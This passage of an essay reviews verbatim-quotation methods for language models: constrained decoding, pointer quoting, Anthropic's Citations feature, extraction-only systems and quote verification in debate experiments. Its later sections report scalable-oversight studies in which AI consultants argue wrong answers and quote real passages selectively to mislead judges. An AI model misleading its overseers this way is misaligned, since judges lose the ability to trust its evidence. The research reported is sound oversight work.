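| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
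|---|---|---|---|
| ReClaim, Qwen | 58.22 | 43.96 | 33.55 |
| ReClaim, Gemma | 42.16 | 10.31 | 13.12 |
| Search after answering | 75.07 | 16.83 | 32.70 |

ReClaim beat FullCite's constraint on all three datasets with Qwen. With Gemma, it beat the constraint on ASQA but did much worse on the other two, so the choice of model evidently matters as much as the choice of method.

The FullCite comparison may be unfair to ReClaim. Yeginbergen and colleagues describe ReClaim as writing a claim and then the evidence, but Xia and colleagues designed it to quote first and then write a claim based on the quote. If Yeginbergen and colleagues ran it in the order they describe, they removed one of its main features.

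In ReClaim's own tests, between 72% and 78% of the quoted text matched the source when the model had only instructions and examples, and all of it matched with the constraint. Xia and colleagues built two constrained versions. In one, a single model wrote both quotes and claims, and another model judged 68% to 70% of the claims fully supported. In the other, a separate model wrote the claims and could see only the quotes and the answer so far, which raised that share to between 90% and 92%. Both versions quoted exactly, so the improvement came from how they wrote the claims. However, writing out whole sentences often more than doubled the length of the output.

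The plain search scored higher than every version of FullCite on ASQA and ExpertQA, for both documents and spans. Yeginbergen and colleagues call FullCite the most balanced approach, but on those datasets this is true only if the similarity score is weighted heavily. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found a similar advantage in coverage for citations added to a finished draft. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, these covered 74% of the expected sources, compared with 27% for citations written with the text. But the citations written with the text were correct more often, at 94% compared with 75%. That study didn't test repairs to near-verbatim quotes.

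### Ratings by people and by GPT-5.4

Qwen's similarity scores fell on every dataset when the system enforced quotes, but this is weak evidence that the quotes supported the claims less well. The researchers point out that a model that writes a claim and a quote together tends to make them resemble each other, whether or not the source backs the claim. Similarity scores are also poor at detecting negation. For example, "The drug lowers blood pressure" would probably score well against "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure".

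Two of the researchers therefore rated 50 examples from 1 to 5 for support and relevance, as did GPT-5.4. They disagreed mostly between scores of 1 and 2, which both mean no real support. GPT-5.4 then rated all three strategies. Its average scores were high for support and slightly lower for relevance, and alignment scored highest. But the 50 examples all came from Gemma with alignment, so the ranking of the strategies depends entirely on GPT-5.4.

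### The cost of guaranteeing exact text

Alignment and the constraint both produce quotes made of source text, so the difference between their results can't show how much is lost by requiring exact wording. Prompting is the only version that doesn't guarantee verbatim quotes, but it also had no retries. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as Menick and colleagues' GopherCite comparison, where the versions also differed in several ways at once.

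Other experiments suggest that models can be restricted to verbatim text with few failures and little slowdown. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026), models had to copy a whole text and label certain passages, with a mask that allowed only the source text and valid labels. All but 0.022% of 255,312 outputs reproduced the text exactly, and the mask caused no measurable slowdown. The failures all came from reasoning models that ran out of tokens or never finished reasoning. When the models instead listed the passages and software searched for them afterward, 8.5% of the passages were lost. The tests included Qwen3-8B, so constraining that model does not inevitably cause the high refusal rates seen in FullCite.

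In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported losses from constraints come from changes to the prompt or output format. When they held both fixed, a mask raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a letter puzzle from 69.4% to 72.4%. They also prove that a mask that permits the correct output can't make it less likely, because removing other tokens only makes the permitted ones more likely.

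That proof is compatible with the distortion described two sections ago, where masking barely raised the chance of the relevant quote, about heart rate, but made the quote about blood pressure far more likely. Alignment with retries could avoid this. FullCite's threshold would reject the model's most likely draft, "the drug lowers heart rate", and the model would generate another. With unlimited retries at the same temperature, nearly all the accepted quotes would be about heart rate. FullCite's three retries at rising temperatures only approximate this, but rejecting and retrying is a plausible reason for alignment to yield better evidence than masking.

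Stronger models, such as most of those in the clinical test, would leave alignment with few quotes to repair.

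## Quotes copied or checked by ordinary software

Alignment repairs quotes that a model has already written. In pointer quoting, the model only names a passage, and ordinary software copies the text into the answer. Software can also leave the model's quotes unchanged and mark for the reader which ones match the source.

### Deterministic Quoting

Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting* (2024), describes a form of pointer quoting that he and two colleagues developed at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. It works as follows:

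1. Software divides the documents into passages, preferably paragraphs, and stores each one with a unique identifier.
2. When a user asks a question, a search finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt with their identifiers.
3. The model answers in its own words and adds quotes, each with the identifier of its passage.
4. Software discards the model's version of each quote, looks up the identifier in the database and inserts the stored text.
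5. The interface displays the stored text in a blue box with a link to the source, and the model's prose on a white background.

Suppose the model answers a question about the drug trial and gives the identifier "Trial report, Results, paragraph 3". If its draft of the quote has "increases" where the report has "raises", the reader never sees the mistake.

The model could skip the draft and write only the identifier, which would be faster, but the draft can help catch errors. If the draft looks nothing like the stored passage, the model has probably given the wrong identifier. The basic version doesn't compare the two, though Yeung suggests matching on text similarity as an improvement.

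### When the identifier is wrong or missing

If the identifier matches nothing in the database, the software treats the quotation as invalid. The developer then has to decide what the reader sees. Removing only the quote would leave the claim in the answer without evidence.

A wrong identifier that belongs to another passage is more dangerous, because the lookup succeeds. One of Yeung's examples ends in "G43.1", the code for migraine with aura in an international classification of diseases. A wrong final digit could fetch the entry for another kind of migraine, and the blue box would look just as trustworthy. Ambiguous names can also fetch the wrong passage, since several documents may have a "Section 1: Introduction" and a collection may hold several revisions of one document.

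If the model gives no identifier, the software has nothing to insert, and the claim appears as ordinary prose. Yeung suggests detecting and rejecting such answers. This could lead the model to quote poor passages, as GopherCite did when it had to quote something.

Yeung's team compared the basic version with an ordinary system on 60 unpublished test cases. The blue boxes contained no hallucinations, as the design ensures. Hallucinations elsewhere in the answers fell from 12% to 2%, the share of relevant quotes rose from 90% to 92%, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%. If these are shares of 60 answers, hallucinations fell from about seven answers to one, relevant quotes rose by about one answer, and the number of questions answered rose by three. Even the drop in hallucinations could be due to chance.

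### Anthropic's Citations feature

In 2025 Anthropic added pointer quoting to its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Willison connects this to Yeung's method and notes that Anthropic's feature handles the difficult parts for the developer.

According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row, but not part of one. A developer who wants different units, such as the turns of an interview, can supply them as separate blocks, which the software does not divide further.

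The answer comes back in pieces, and each piece can include a list of citations. A citation contains the exact source text, the document's number and title, and a location, which is a range of characters for plain text, pages for a PDF, or blocks if the developer supplied them.

If the trial sentence were a whole document and Claude answered that the drug raises heart rate, the citation would contain all sixteen words, "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure but the drug raises heart rate", and give the character range 0 to 87. Claude couldn't cite "the drug lowers blood pressure" alone. The developer also doesn't pay for the quoted text as output, because Claude writes only a reference in a standard format and software fills in the words.

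In its May 2026 documentation, Anthropic wrote that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantees that the cited words come from a document the developer supplied, but not that they support the claim.

Claims may also lack citations. The November 2026 version explains how to have Claude fill in a list of fields from a document, with a citation for each. Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. If the prompt asks only for JSON, the response may contain few or no citations.

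The guarantee also doesn't cover Claude's own sentences, which arrive separately from the cited text. If a product displays those sentences with a small link to each citation, most readers will see only words that the model wrote. Readers benefit from the exact copying only if the product displays the cited text itself.

Claude can't cite images, or scanned PDFs that contain no extractable text, so it couldn't quote a dosage table that exists only as a picture. It can read a document's title and any background notes the developer adds, but it can't cite them either.

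Anthropic also reports that the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant passages, but gives no figures.

### ACL-Verbatim

Another way to keep invented words from readers is to show them none of the model's prose. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers queries about computational linguistics using only passages from research papers. A search finds sections of up to 5,000 characters, and an extractor picks out the parts that answer the query.

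The extractor is a model with 150 million parameters that classifies tokens and writes no text. It reads the query and a section together and gives each token a probability of being relevant. Software keeps the tokens that reach a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.2. It then drops passages shorter than ten characters and joins passages no more than twenty characters apart.

These clean-up rules can help or hurt. Suppose the extractor marks "we found" and "evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure" but misses the "no" between them. Joining the two passages would restore the "no". But if the software drops short passages first, it removes "we found", which has only eight characters, and the reader sees only "evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure".

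To test extractors, the researchers had a language model write queries about randomly chosen sections, then shorten them to resemble real searches. This produced 906 queries, and the researchers annotated five search results for each of the first 20. They judged 47 of the 100 results relevant and highlighted 78 passages in them. The amount varied widely. For one query about parsing, they highlighted 92 of one section's 4,700 characters and 1,447 of another's 1,902.

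The small model learned from about 21,000 examples labelled by Qwen 3.6 35B, a model more than 200 times its size. The table compares it with larger models prompted to extract passages. F1 combines the first two columns into one score.

| Extractor | Share of extracted words that people had highlighted | Share of highlighted words extracted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 |
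| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompted to extract more | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted to extract more | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 |

The small model did better than its teacher partly because it often extracted nothing. It returned no passage for 60 of the 100 search results, while Mistral Small returned none for 35. This helped because 53 of the results were irrelevant. But the small model captured only 28 of the 78 highlighted passages in full.

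The small model's five-point lead over GLM-5 is weak evidence, because the test has only twenty queries. The researchers annotated the data themselves and couldn't properly measure how far annotators agreed. They also report the small model's score at the threshold that worked best on these same 100 results, which slightly inflates it. The low scores for every extractor are more informative, because they show that choosing the right text is still hard, even though software can easily copy it exactly.

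### Marking quotes in a debate

A model can also write its own quotes, which software then checks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to help judges who couldn't read the source. Two language models read a science fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. After three rounds, the judge, who was either a person or another model, chose an answer.

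The debaters put each quote between tags. Software removed punctuation and capital letters from the quote and the story, then searched the story for the quote. It labelled the quote verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. Human judges saw verified quotes highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow. Model judges saw the labels as text, with an instruction to trust only verified quotes. The software didn't check quotes that a debater left untagged.

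This search would reject the splice "we found no evidence that ... the drug raises heart rate", because the words on either side of the dots aren't next to each other in the source. But it would accept a question quoted as a statement. If a report contained the question "the drug lowers blood pressure?", a debater could drop the question mark and still get a green quote.

Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, did so 76% and 48% of the time. These gains don't measure how much the marks helped, because the debates also gave the judges arguments and quotes.

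Khan and colleagues ran debates with only arguments, with only quotes, and with both. GPT-4-Turbo judged least accurately with arguments alone and most accurately with quotes alone. A debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words. However, removing the quotes also removed the marks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the quotes from the effect of the marks.

Another experiment did isolate the effect of the labels by changing nothing else in debates on 150 questions. For example, the researchers relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified. With the early instructions, the model judge was about equally accurate whatever the labels, so it was ignoring them. After the researchers explained the labels more explicitly, its accuracy was high when the side with the wrong answer had unverified quotes, and low when the side with the right answer did.

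So marks can strongly affect a model judge, but only if its instructions explain them well. The judge in this experiment discounted the relabelled quotes even though they were genuine, so a checker that rejects a genuine quote over a stray hyphen could mislead a judge in the same way.

There was no equivalent experiment with human judges. Sixteen of the 21 judges answered a survey, and 81% of those said they relied mostly on quotes, but this doesn't show whether they would have trusted unmarked quotes just as much.

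### Genuine quotes for a wrong answer

Selective quotation can still mislead a judge when software marks which quotes are verbatim. In a variant called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The model could quote real passages that seemed to support its answer and omit those that didn't. Human judges chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies, compared with 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the model.

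Debate helps because the opponent can quote the missing passage, but only if the opponent finds it. In 67% of the errors in debates, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotes poorly. In an earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), 35% of the material AI debaters quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges did no better with AI debates than with AI consultants.

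Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the experiment with other models and two more reading tasks, using the same kind of labels. Debate again led to more accurate judgments than consultancy or no help, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than with no help. But all four judges did best when they could read the article themselves instead of relying on verified quotes.

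Kenton and colleagues suggest that quote verification contributed more to Khan and colleagues' results than argument did. They base this on the debates with only quotes, which show that quotes were more useful than arguments but not whether the marks helped. Their own experiment didn't vary the marks, so it replicates the benefit of debate but doesn't test the effect of the marks.

When they asked models for a "quote", the models tended to look for a character's dialogue, and found nothing in articles without characters. Asking for a "passage" worked better.

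### How much text to quote

Yeung prefers paragraphs to pages because short passages are easier to read, but they are also easier to take out of context. Even a complete sentence can mislead when quoted alone. Suppose the trial report said, "Our hypothesis was simple. The drug lowers blood pressure. The results did not support it." A pointer to the middle sentence would produce an exact quote that contradicts the report.

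Software can reduce this risk by showing the sentences on either side of the quote, perhaps in a lighter color. It already has the quote's location, so this requires no extra output from the model. Quoting whole paragraphs would also help, but it makes it harder to see which words support the claim.

Copyright, by contrast, may lead a company to cap the length of quotes so that its product doesn't reproduce too much of a protected work. US fair use law sets no word limit, so any cap comes from the company's own caution or from a contract with a publisher.

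A low cap can change what a quote means. The trial sentence has sixteen words, so a cap of fifteen would exclude the full sentence but allow its first ten words, which report the blood-pressure finding fairly. A cap of seven would exclude the eight-word phrase "no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure" but still allow the misleading "the drug lowers blood pressure".

Length limits are hard to apply to pointer quoting because the software inserts whole passages. Cutting passages off automatically is risky because the end of a sentence often contains a qualification. Khan and colleagues' software shortened arguments that ran over the word limit. If the cut fell inside a quote, the software closed the quote there and checked what was left, so half a sentence could still be labeled verified. When a passage is too long to quote fairly, a paraphrase with a link to the source and no quotation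 marks is safer.

Licensing also affects which documents a system can quote. Recski and colleagues left out about 5,000 of the 120,034 papers in their collection because other publishers host them under different terms. If the answer to a query appears only in those papers, the system has no good passage to show.

### When a check fails

A checker that finds no match can delete the quote, label it, replace it with the closest passage, as alignment does, or prompt the model again. Labels suit a judge weighing evidence, but a newspaper can't print a labeled quote and leave readers to decide whether it is accurate.

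Repeated attempts can help. Khan and colleagues' debaters used more verified quotes on average when the researchers generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive one. But retrying until a quote passes favors short quotes, because they are easier to match. Suppose a report says "we found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure", and a model misquotes "lowers" as "reduces". After the software rejects the quote, the model could correct the word, or it could shorten the quote to "blood pressure", which would pass without supporting the claim. The software should therefore check again that the new quote supports the claim.

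Looser matching avoids some retries, but the software should then display the source's text instead of the model's version.

### Exact copies of a faulty source

Pointers and checks both rely on the stored text, which may be incomplete. The software that Recski and colleagues used to convert PDFs replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. A quote can therefore match the stored text exactly but lack the equation it refers to. Even a complete text may give outdated advice if it is an old revision of a medical guideline.

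The source may also misquote someone. If a system had stored the Ars Technica article before its retraction, a search would have confirmed both false quotations from Shambaugh, since the article contained those words. The software would have needed his blog post to catch the error. A developer could at least flag any source passage that contains quotation marks, so that someone looks for the original.
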